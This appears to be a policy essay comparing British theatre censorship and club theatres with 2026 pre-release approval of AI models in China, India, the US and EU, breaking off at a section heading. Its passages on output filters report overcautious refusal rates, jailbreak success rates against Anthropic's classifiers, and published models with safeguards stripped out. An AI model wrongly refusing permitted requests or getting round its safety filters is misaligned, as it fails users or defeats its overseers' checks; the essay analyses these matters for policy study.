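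For audiences, joining a club was mostly an inconvenience. Kennet described the requirements as five shillings, a 48-hour wait and a signature on some forms. Lord Birkett's example of a theatre ticket in 1966 cost ten shillings, so joining a club to see a single play could add half again to the price.

The Marquess of Hertford said that anyone who really wanted to see *A Patriot for Me* could have done so quite easily, but that a lot of people missed it because joining the club was "a bit of a bother". People who decided that afternoon to go to the theatre, or who were visiting London for a night, could not go. The plays therefore reached regular theatregoers more easily than anyone else, which a count of performances does not show.

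### Why officials left the clubs alone

The clubs lasted because officials chose not to act against them. No club could have hidden from the Lord Chamberlain. Birkett pointed out that a publisher might sell an illegal book under the counter, but that "it is almost impossible" to do the same with a play of any size, because people have to know about it to come.

Officials had one reason to be cautious because the law was unclear. If the Lord Chamberlain had prosecuted a club and lost, London managers would have known they could avoid censorship by printing membership cards. As long as nobody tested the question, the risk of prosecution probably discouraged some managers from trying.

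Clubs also did little to undermine the purpose of the censorship as its officials had come to see it. Lord Cobbold, the Lord Chamberlain from 1963, told the Lords that its aim was to prevent offence to individuals, groups or the community at large. Someone who had filled in a form and waited two days to see *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof* was unlikely to be shocked by its subject. By contrast, in 1958 officials prosecuted Joan Littlewood's Theatre Workshop, which had submitted a script for a public performance and then improvised. Gardiner, then a barrister, defended the company without a fee, and the magistrates imposed only a token fine.

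The clubs made the system easier to live with. An author whose play the Lord Chamberlain refused could still have it performed and reviewed, and managers could produce it without giving up the protection they valued in a licence. Gardiner said that people sometimes defended the censorship by arguing that a refused play could always go to a club. He replied that this cost the author a great deal of money and might not be legal.

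But as the clubs grew, it became harder to explain what the censorship was for. A week after *A View from the Bridge* opened, The Spectator (1956) said the season made the system look "even more ridiculous", because anybody with five shillings could see a play that the Lord Chamberlain had judged unfit for the public. Kennet joked that the law treated thousands of British citizens as incorruptible because they had paid the fee. Societies that met on a few Sundays a year had not raised this difficulty in the same way, because they really were small and select.

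The Royal Shakespeare Company embarrassed the Lord Chamberlain's office in another way. When the Lord Chamberlain cut several lines from an E. E. Cummings poem that the company wanted to include in a show, the actor reciting it stopped at the forbidden lines and the audience read them in the printed programme.

The office's letters also opened it to ridicule. Kennet read out an exchange about Osborne's musical *The World of Paul Slickey*, in which the Lord Chamberlain would not allow the word "crumpet" for women and Osborne's lawyer offered "muffin" instead. Kennet thought ridicule might do more than injustice to bring about reform.

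### The prosecution over *Saved*

In November 1965 the Royal Court staged another play, Edward Bond's *Saved*, for members of the English Stage Society. The Lord Chamberlain had demanded cuts to the play, in which a group of young men in south London stone a baby to death in its pram, and Bond had refused. The theatre was now using its club for full productions in the same building where it performed licensed plays to the public. Beaumont had done something similar at the Comedy, but this time the authorities prosecuted.

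Foot told the Commons on 8 March 1966 that quite large numbers of police had gone to see *Saved* and *A Patriot for Me* to check whether anyone was breaking the law. The charge was about the lack of a licence, so the court did not have to decide whether *Saved* was obscene. The company argued that it had performed the play as a club. On 7 March Sir Laurence Olivier, one of the country's most famous actors, gave evidence for the company. He praised it for taking "risks on talent" and named Osborne, Arnold Wesker and John Arden among the dramatists it had discovered or encouraged.

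Foot used the case to ask for leave to introduce a bill abolishing the censorship. William Shepherd opposed him, arguing that the prosecution was a warning against abolition. He said the police were involved only because of the special circumstances of this case, but without a censor they would have to judge plays all the time, and he could think of no body of men less suited to it. The House gave Foot leave, but a general election was only weeks away and the bill went no further.

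In April the magistrate convicted the defendants. He held that the Act covered any new play acted for hire, even if everyone in the audience was a member. He gave them a conditional discharge, so they would face no punishment unless they offended again, and ordered them to pay costs. A magistrate's ruling did not bind other courts, but it confirmed the doubts Annan had described in February. The club theatres had lost the legal argument they had relied on for eighty years, but the penalty was too light to deter a determined company.

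Cobbold had said in February that he would see that the Act was enforced while it remained law. The Royal Court was more careful with Bond's next play, *Early Morning*, in which Queen Victoria has a love affair with Florence Nightingale. It was the last play the Lord Chamberlain refused outright. The company performed it for members on 31 March 1968, then replaced a planned second performance with a free dress rehearsal. Like Giffard in 1740, the company was relying on the words "for hire".

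### The committee of 1967 and the Act of 1968

The Lords debate had ended with an agreement to set up a committee of both Houses. Few speakers defended the existing arrangement, but speakers disagreed about what should replace it. Cobbold did not think the head of the royal household should be the censor, and would have preferred an independent body like the one that classified films. He would have risked abolition if obscenity were the only issue, but he was more concerned about violence, religion and offensive portrayals of living people. Lord Willis, a playwright, wanted to abolish the censorship completely.

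Several speakers preferred a voluntary licence. A manager could apply for one and be safe from prosecution, or stage a play without one and risk prosecution. A parliamentary committee in 1909 and a bill in 1949 had proposed similar schemes. Lord Norwich objected that 99% of theatre licensees would still apply, because the licence offered such valuable protection at so little cost.

The new committee's chairman, George Strauss, at first expected two or three minority reports because its members were so varied. In the end they were unanimous, including Lord Scarbrough, who had been Lord Chamberlain before Cobbold and had defended some form of censorship in the debate. The report of 19 June 1967 recommended ending all censorship before performance, national or local, according to UK Parliament's *Joint Committee on Censorship of the Theatre Report*.

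Strauss set out the committee's reasoning in the Commons debate reported in Hansard (1968). One man could stop a play without appeal, and nobody had suggested an acceptable person or body to replace him. Cobbold had proposed the Arts Council, which horrified Goodman, and the committee thought no organisation could both support playwrights and censor them. Strauss named eleven other democracies without a theatre censor and said nobody could claim the theatre had corrupted their morals.

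Cobbold had argued that censorship protected the casual theatregoer from shock. The committee replied that people went to the theatre voluntarily, and usually gave it more thought than going to the cinema or turning on the television. It preferred to let individuals decide, "with full knowledge", what sort of play to see. The clubs had worked in much the same way, except that their audiences also had to pay a fee and wait two days. The committee also rejected a special rule against portraying the Queen, because it would be hard to draft and newspapers had no such rule.

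Commercial managers opposed the change almost unanimously. Marcus Worsley, who put their case in the Commons, said that a West End production cost between £30,000 and £50,000 and that managers would not risk that much without a licence. He predicted that a short period of freedom would be followed by a ruinous trial, after which the theatre would be more cautious than before.

Strauss's bill tried to reduce that risk. Any prosecution for obscenity needed the Attorney-General's consent, so an offended spectator could not take a theatre to court alone. A defendant could also argue that the performance was for the public good, for example because of its value as drama. The penalties were still serious. A magistrate could impose six months in prison or a fine of £400, and a higher court could impose three years and an unlimited fine.

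The new offence applied to clubs too, as Strauss made clear. But clubs no longer had any reason to keep the public out. The Act received royal assent on 26 July 1968 and took effect two months later.

The Comedy season probably mattered most in 1958, when it helped to change the rule on homosexuality. That concession removed the best-known grievance and may even have delayed abolition, since Kennet's committee responded by dropping its bill. Feingold gives the season rather too much credit in describing it as the event that undermined the censorship and prepared the way for its abolition. Ten more years passed before the Act, and in his opening speech Strauss relied on the lack of an appeal, the absurdity of particular decisions and the example of other countries. He mentioned clubs only to say that his bill would not exempt them.

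### Did censorship produce the fringe?

The fringe is a loose name for small theatres and companies outside the commercial mainstream, often in rooms not built as theatres. Many of the earlier ones were clubs, but that alone does not show that censorship created the fringe. If small theatres had existed mainly to escape the Lord Chamberlain, their number should have fallen after September 1968, when any theatre could stage the same plays.

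Fringe and club theatres became more common after censorship ended in Camden, the best-documented part of London. Schiele found in *Post-War Theatre in Camden* that almost all professional performances there in 1945 took place in privately owned buildings designed as theatres. The exception was the Unity, a Labour movement group in a converted mission hall. She lists eight fringe or club theatres that operated in the borough at some point up to 1983, not counting those in pubs, colleges and council buildings. Two of them, the Open Space and the Round House, started as theatres in 1968, and the New End and the Donmar Warehouse followed in the 1970s. Three of the eight had closed by 1983, but none closed before 1975, too long after censorship ended for that to be a likely cause.

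Camden is only one borough, and it includes part of the West End, so it may not be typical. But its theatres had many reasons to be small besides the Lord Chamberlain. The borough's independent local theatres had gone by the 1960s, and property developers had taken half of its West End theatres by 1985. New companies moved into whatever buildings they could afford. The Round House was a Victorian engine shed that the playwright Arnold Wesker had hoped to turn into an arts centre. When his campaign failed, the management let it to any production whose backers could pay.

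The Arts Council also helped, with grants to the Round House and to the Open Space, which the director Charles Marowitz founded and ran with Thelma Holt. Marowitz wanted a place for his own adaptations and collages of classic plays, and for productions that changed the whole room around the audience. He also put on shows at lunchtime and late at night. A West End manager with £30,000 to recover would probably not have staged such work, even without a censor.

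Abolition may have helped such companies to grow, because the old rules on scripts had made it difficult for actors to improvise or change a show from night to night. Some of the growth after 1968 could therefore have come from work that censorship had stopped, although nobody has measured how much.

The word "fringe" comes from Edinburgh, where eight companies performed uninvited alongside the first International Festival in 1947. They were avoiding the festival's selection process, not the Lord Chamberlain, whose powers also covered Scotland. Clubs were used for satire as well as experimental theatre. At the Establishment, a nightclub that the comedian Peter Cook and a partner opened in Soho in 1961, performers could mock living politicians without submitting a script for approval.

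Censorship explains why theatregoers had to fill in a form to see a play at the Comedy, an 800-seat theatre run by the leading managers in London. Once it ended, shows of that size no longer needed a club, and *Hair* went straight into the Shaftesbury, one of the largest theatres in Camden. The smaller clubs had a different economic basis, and similar theatres existed where there was no censor to avoid. Kennet's committee had looked at the United States in 1958 and found that the more a production cost, the less daring it was, because local enthusiasts might have it banned in Boston. He told the Lords, "Anything of interest in the theatre has to be done cheaply in America."

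## Which AI systems need approval before release

The Examiner of Plays read scripts to decide whether their content was acceptable. China's internet regulator does something similar before an AI system is released, mainly checking whether it will produce forbidden content. American officials reviewing AI before release in 2026 have mostly wanted to know what a model can do, above all whether it can break into computers.

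The difference affects how easily a developer can comply. A chatbot that fails a content test can usually pass after its developer retrains it or adds a filter, much as Massinger got his refused play licensed by moving the story to the ancient world. A model that is too good at finding software flaws is harder to fix, because the same skill makes it good at programming. Officials who worry about that skill tend to delay the model's release or limit who can use it.

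### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. These services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. That phrase is broad enough to cover almost any chatbot that can discuss the news. It also appears in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) treats as the start of Chinese AI regulation.

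In practice, officials can reject a service submitted for "filing", though the word suggests only sending in a form. The Lord Chamberlain's power to forbid plays likewise became a power to license them.

A provider applies to the internet regulator's office in its province. It submits a report of its security self-assessment, along with its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company whose app only calls a model that another provider has already filed completes a simpler registration with the local office.

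A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, set out the tests. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the system's answers must be acceptable.

The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The latter cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might block entirely. In tests on at least 300 questions sampled from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

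The Chinese test requires a model to keep its wrongful refusals below 5%, a limit the Lord Chamberlain never faced when refusing plays. But a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, whereas a playwright had to remove every line the Examiner marked. Because the test covers only a sample of answers, the regulator also expects the provider to keep filtering them after launch.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for the review. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) quotes an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model failed at the first attempt. The company was not sure why, so it asked its competitors how they had passed. It passed on the second attempt, and the process took months. The Examiner did not have to give authors reasons for his decisions either.

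A provider that launches anyway risks a warning, an order to correct the problem or a suspension of the service. The regulator can have other agencies block access from China to services based abroad. The measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. An earlier draft, published in April 2023, had no such exemption.

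By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The new filings for September and October included three services that run on the user's phone, so running a model there does not exempt its provider from the rule. Every approved app must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

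The list has been growing faster. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them filed that year, or about 37 a month. The 497 added in the first ten months of 2026 average about 50 a month. The pace was uneven. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records 48 in January and February combined, and 133 in September and October.

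The regulator publishes the services it accepts but not the ones it rejects, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate like the ones for the Lord Chamberlain. In the first phase of a campaign in 2026, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the two official lists. These products were not necessarily all unlicensed, because the campaign also removed over six million pieces of illegal content, and a product with a filing number can still break other rules.

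### India's two-week permission rule

India tried a simpler rule. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent large internet platforms an advisory saying they needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. The platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

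The advisory did not specify what to submit, who would examine it, by what standard or how long that would take, and it set no procedure for a refusal. Every generative model makes mistakes, so it was also unclear which ones were not "unreliable". A few days earlier a minister had accused Google's chatbot Gemini of breaking Indian law with an answer about whether the prime minister was a fascist, so the worry was at least partly about content.

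Developers objected at once. On 4 March the same minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the rule was for significant platforms and that start-ups did not need permission. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that still required labels but no longer required permission. The rule is poor evidence about displacement because it ended before much activity could have moved elsewhere. It does show how much administrative work a licence requires, since India announced one without an office to issue it.

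### The American order of June 2026

The United States had no general rule about releasing AI models when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. The order, which deals with cyber capabilities, tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

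Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose the partners. That release is limited to the partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

Taking part is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, published the day of the order, concluded that the government had no veto and developers kept control of their release dates. On paper, a model had no standard to pass and could not be refused release. The president may have had little choice. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have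 imposed mandatory licensing by order without existing authority from Congress.

Agencies finished the detailed framework in August. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. According to a description quoted by the Center for American Progress, the framework covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That description does not limit the review to hacking, and its threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model.

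Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train for a published hacking test and attackers could learn from it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the test classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the review applies to them.

### An export licence for two models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to require an export licence for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, notifying the company by letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic needed the licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

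The export restriction also stopped Americans from using the models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that Friday. This was the June shutdown that Rasser describes. The company presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It expected a wider release within weeks. The law firm 植德律师事务所 lists GPT-5.6's release among the events of July.

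In July CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice the developers had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' reprint of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Several commentators think the voluntary review amounts to a licensing requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with the Foundation about regulation, also calls it de facto licensing. They have a good case. A developer can legally skip the review, but it now has a strong reason to ask first, because it knows the Commerce Department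 can take a model away from every customer with one letter. The case would be weaker if the letter to Anthropic was the only one of its kind. Because the framework is unpublished, it is hard to tell how often officials have objected to a model or what they have asked developers to change.

In late September the leading developers also signed an accord with the administration's AI task force. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. On 3 December the two sides agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Under these terms, the auditors monitor safety but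 do not license models.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not made approval compulsory. In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary would be able to ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The bill would also let the government block the release of certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A separate proposal for 45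 days of access to new models has also failed to pass Congress.

Three more proposals were under consideration in early December. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), with the Senate draft added.

| Proposal | Who would test the model | Power over release | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not agreed | Government could block certain unsafe models; company could go to court | No text published by mid-September; talks stalled later that month |
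| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; commerce secretary could block release | Discussion draft in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal standards | Revised House bill |

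Only the MONITOR Act is full prior licensing, because a developer would need the authority's explicit approval before releasing a model. Under the other three, a developer could release a model unless somebody stopped it, which is closer to the wording of the 1737 Act. The difference may be small in practice, as it was for the theatre, because few companies would spend heavily on a launch while an official was still deciding whether to forbid it.

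The SAFE AI Act would also go further than the others because its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, and regulators could limit how fast a company's models improve. But most of its provisions would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, given how quickly the models change.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, has not become law. It would combine a permit scheme with a ban on the most powerful systems. Developers could not apply for approval of a banned system, so the ban would provide no more evidence about licensing than Parliament's ban on plays in 1642.

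### European duties without a licence

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 usually doesn't require official approval before a company puts an AI system on the market. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, normally checks its own product against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that it complies, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and enters the system in an EU database. For some biometric systems, an outside body must do the check. A similar rule for plays would have let theatre managers check their own scripts against published rules and declare that they complied.

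Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. It does not have to wait for an answer before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer, and it can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer launching in Europe therefore mainly risks a penalty afterwards, much as English theatres did after 1968. The Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market.

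### Filters that read every answer

An output filter comes closest to the Examiner because, unlike these reviews, it covers what a particular user will see. It is usually a second, smaller AI model that screens an answer as the main model writes it. The provider normally chooses the filter and writes its rules, as if a theatre manager were censoring his own plays. In China, the state writes the list of forbidden subjects and the provider uses its filter to apply it.

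*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built filters against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The team listed permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language, allowing a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas. A language model generated many examples of each, and the team trained the filters on them. One filter checks the user's request. The other estimates, after each new word or part of a word, whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through.

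In automated tests with 10,000 attempts to trick the model, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. With the filters, the model refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic. That was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, a difference small enough to be chance. The filters also added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues report a version that needs less computing and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

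A rate of 0.38% is almost the share of plays that the Lord Chamberlain refused in the ten years before 1909, but he refused only about 30 plays in that time. At the same rate, a service that answers a hundred million requests a day would wrongly block 380,000 of them. Each mistake does much less harm to the user than a refusal did to a playwright. Bernard Shaw had to wait until 1925 for the public performance of a refused play, while a user can rephrase a blocked question in a few seconds.

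A filter with a low error rate can still block mostly harmless requests. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous and that a filter catches 95% of those. Out of a million requests, it correctly blocks 95. If it also blocks 0.38% of the harmless ones, it wrongly blocks about 3,800, so 98% of its blocks are mistakes. At 0.05%, it wrongly blocks about 500, and 84% of its blocks are still mistakes. Chemists and security researchers probably have harmless requests blocked far more often than other users do, because their ordinary questions resemble the forbidden ones. An average over all traffic doesn't show this difference. These users also have the best professional reasons to look for another model.

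The Chinese limit of 5% is not comparable with either of Anthropic's figures because it applies to questions that assessors have chosen for being close to sensitive subjects. A filter makes more mistakes on such questions than on ordinary requests, such as those for recipes.

### Is approval a prior restraint on speech?

American courts turned Blackstone's suspicion of licensing into a rule of constitutional law. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court said that any system of prior restraints carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". Critics argue that requiring approval for AI models is such a system, because people write with models and read their output. On this view, an official who can stop a release can stop much speech that nobody has yet examined.

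The best precedent for this argument also involved an export licence. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and the applicant had no prompt way to get a judge's decision. Both objections would apply to the letter that Anthropic received. But the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the decision has no force as a precedent. Programmers also write and read source code like Bernstein's to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way, so it is less clear that publishing them is speech.

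Defenders of approval reply that a test for hacking ability does not test opinions. They say the government is checking what a product can do, as it does with aircraft and medicines, and that the same test would apply to a model that wrote only computer code. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the US Supreme Court accepted a permit system for large events in parks because it did not depend on what people meant to say. Officials had to follow reasonably clear standards, and an applicant could go to court.

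For films, where officials did judge content, the Court was stricter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it let a state require films to be submitted in advance only if the censor had to prove his case to a judge quickly and could hold up the film only briefly in the meantime. The Lord Chamberlain's system would have failed this test, since nobody could appeal against his decisions.

The reply works well for a narrow review of dangerous capabilities with published criteria and a route to court, which is roughly what the Senate negotiators had in mind. It would not work for an American version of the Chinese content test, because officials applying that test judge the political content of the system's output. The framework of August 2026 falls between these two cases. Its purpose is security, but it has no published standards, so a court could not easily check whether officials had kept to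 that purpose.

The government also could not defend the system just by saying that developers take part voluntarily. The commission in *Bantam Books* had no power to ban anything. It sent book distributors lists of objectionable books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. The Court looked at how the distributors had behaved in response and treated the notices as censorship.

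But someone whose model was blocked would have to bring the case, and the large developers have reasons not to quarrel with the officials who review their next release. Lawfare reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the June order "gets the balance right", and that Anthropic also welcomed it. London's commercial theatre managers had a similar view of the Lord Chamberlain's licensing of plays.

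## Moving to AI models that anyone can download

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 was able to cut off users of two models worldwide because Anthropic ran them on its own computers. It could not have cut off people who had already downloaded an open-weight model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a business can keep using its copy even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

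A person running a downloaded model also has no provider who could suspend their account. As Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt note in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the developer does not oversee what the user does with the model.

Users can also share the models they modify. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned, in a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to IANS, this became public only when an independent developer identified the original model.

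London's club theatres never had this kind of privacy, because they had to attract an audience. A downloaded model is more like a printed copy of a banned play, which people could read at home. But the download gives people full use of the model, whereas those who bought *Polly* in 1729 still could not see it performed.

However, many users of open-weight models rely on companies such as Fireworks, which run the models on their own computers and sell access. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. An authority could order such a company to add a filter or drop a model, as it could with any hosted service. The customers could then find another host or run the model themselves, which they could not do if the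 developer had kept the weights private.

### How far behind the open models are

People who leave the best hosted service for a downloaded model have to accept a less capable one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the difference in days by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability.

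On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

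Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models' usual lag at about four months. The lag may be longer for hacking, the ability that most concerns American officials. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The House report suggests a gap of about five months. It says an American developer found in September that the newest open model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

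An approval rule that delays hosted models would shorten the lag. If a review had held up Claude Fable 5.1 for 30 days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had still come out on 4 November, the lag would have been 34 days instead of 64. With a delay of 90 days, the period in an early draft of the American order, Kimi would have come out 26 days before the hosted model it matched.

This assumes that the open-weight developers would have worked just as fast, but they might have been slower. The House report says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities, which they could not have done with a model still waiting for approval.

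### Hardware, skill and hosting sites

The largest open-weight models do not fit on an ordinary computer. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they need 408 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta's model runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's desktop computers for professionals. A small business could afford two, but few people would buy them just to avoid a filter.

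People with cheaper equipment have to accept a weaker model. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best open model was only three points behind the best closed one in September. Restricting the choice to models that run on a single server lowers the top score by ten points, and restricting it to those that run on one graphics processor lowers it by 23. The 93-day lag therefore applies to people who have expensive hardware or pay a host.

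Running a model also takes some skill. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high computing costs as a difficulty with open models, 23% named the complexity of installing and running them, and only 12% reported no major challenges. Most people who aren't developers would presumably find it harder, although they can get ready-made apps for small models.

Users also have to find a model, and most of them look on a few large websites. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call developers and these sites critical bottlenecks in the supply of models used to make fake sexual videos. An authority that could not search every laptop could still order a large site to remove a file. People who had already downloaded the file would keep it, but the model would be harder for new users to find.

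### Counts of altered models

Some people publish versions of open-weight models without the developer's safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 originals of these versions and 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 for each original, on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. Other people hold the copies in their own accounts, so a model stays available after the site deletes the original.

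Three accounts had published 52% of the copies, and one of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A site that wanted to reduce the supply could start with the largest accounts.

These figures measure supply, regardless of how many people use each file. They are also approximate. 10a Labs counted pages on the site, so the same model can appear more than once. It also used a language model to sort 17,727 candidates, and some are probably in the wrong category.

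The counts also don't show that a restriction caused anyone to move. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after October 2025. 10a Labs attributes the increase to the work becoming easier, which could have happened without any change in the rules for hosted services. We can't calculate a displacement ratio because nobody knows how many people would have used altered models if hosted services had no safeguards.

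The same researchers found 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models. Developers began producing these applications faster in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install and some months before the number of models rose sharply. The difficulty of installing models therefore seems to have limited this route more than a shortage of them did.

### AI Dungeon's filter

Cases in which a restriction came first provide better evidence of displacement. One of the earliest involves AI Dungeon, a game in which players type what their characters do and a language model continues the story. In 2021 its maker, Latitude, relied on a hosted model from OpenAI.

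Early that year Latitude learned that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company's own account, says that OpenAI then prohibited such content. Latitude agreed with the rule, but had to either write a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. It wrote its own and released it in April. The game had more than a million users, and Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon Was Changing the Face of AI Generated Content* describes them as "up in arms".

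Even players who did not want the forbidden stories had several reasons to be angry. The filter blocked innocent stories, the company banned some people by mistake, and moderators read private adventures to check them. The model itself wrote some of the offending text, because its training data had contained unsafe material, so players could lose their accounts over passages they had not written.

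Some of these players moved to rival writing services built on open-weight models, and others ran open models themselves. Some of the movement happened inside the game. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Latitude announced in August 2021 that it would use its own models for requests that triggered OpenAI's filter. Players could then continue stories that OpenAI's filter had blocked, as long as they followed Latitude's rules. Latitude also stopped reading private stories that month, and later changed its main AI provider.

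Given the order of events, the filter probably caused some players to leave. We don't know how many, or how many left because of its mistakes and the loss of privacy. If those were the main reasons, a more accurate filter that forbade the same content, with no one reading private stories, would have driven away far fewer players. The company now says that players rarely have trouble with its filters.

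### Civitai's ban on models of real people

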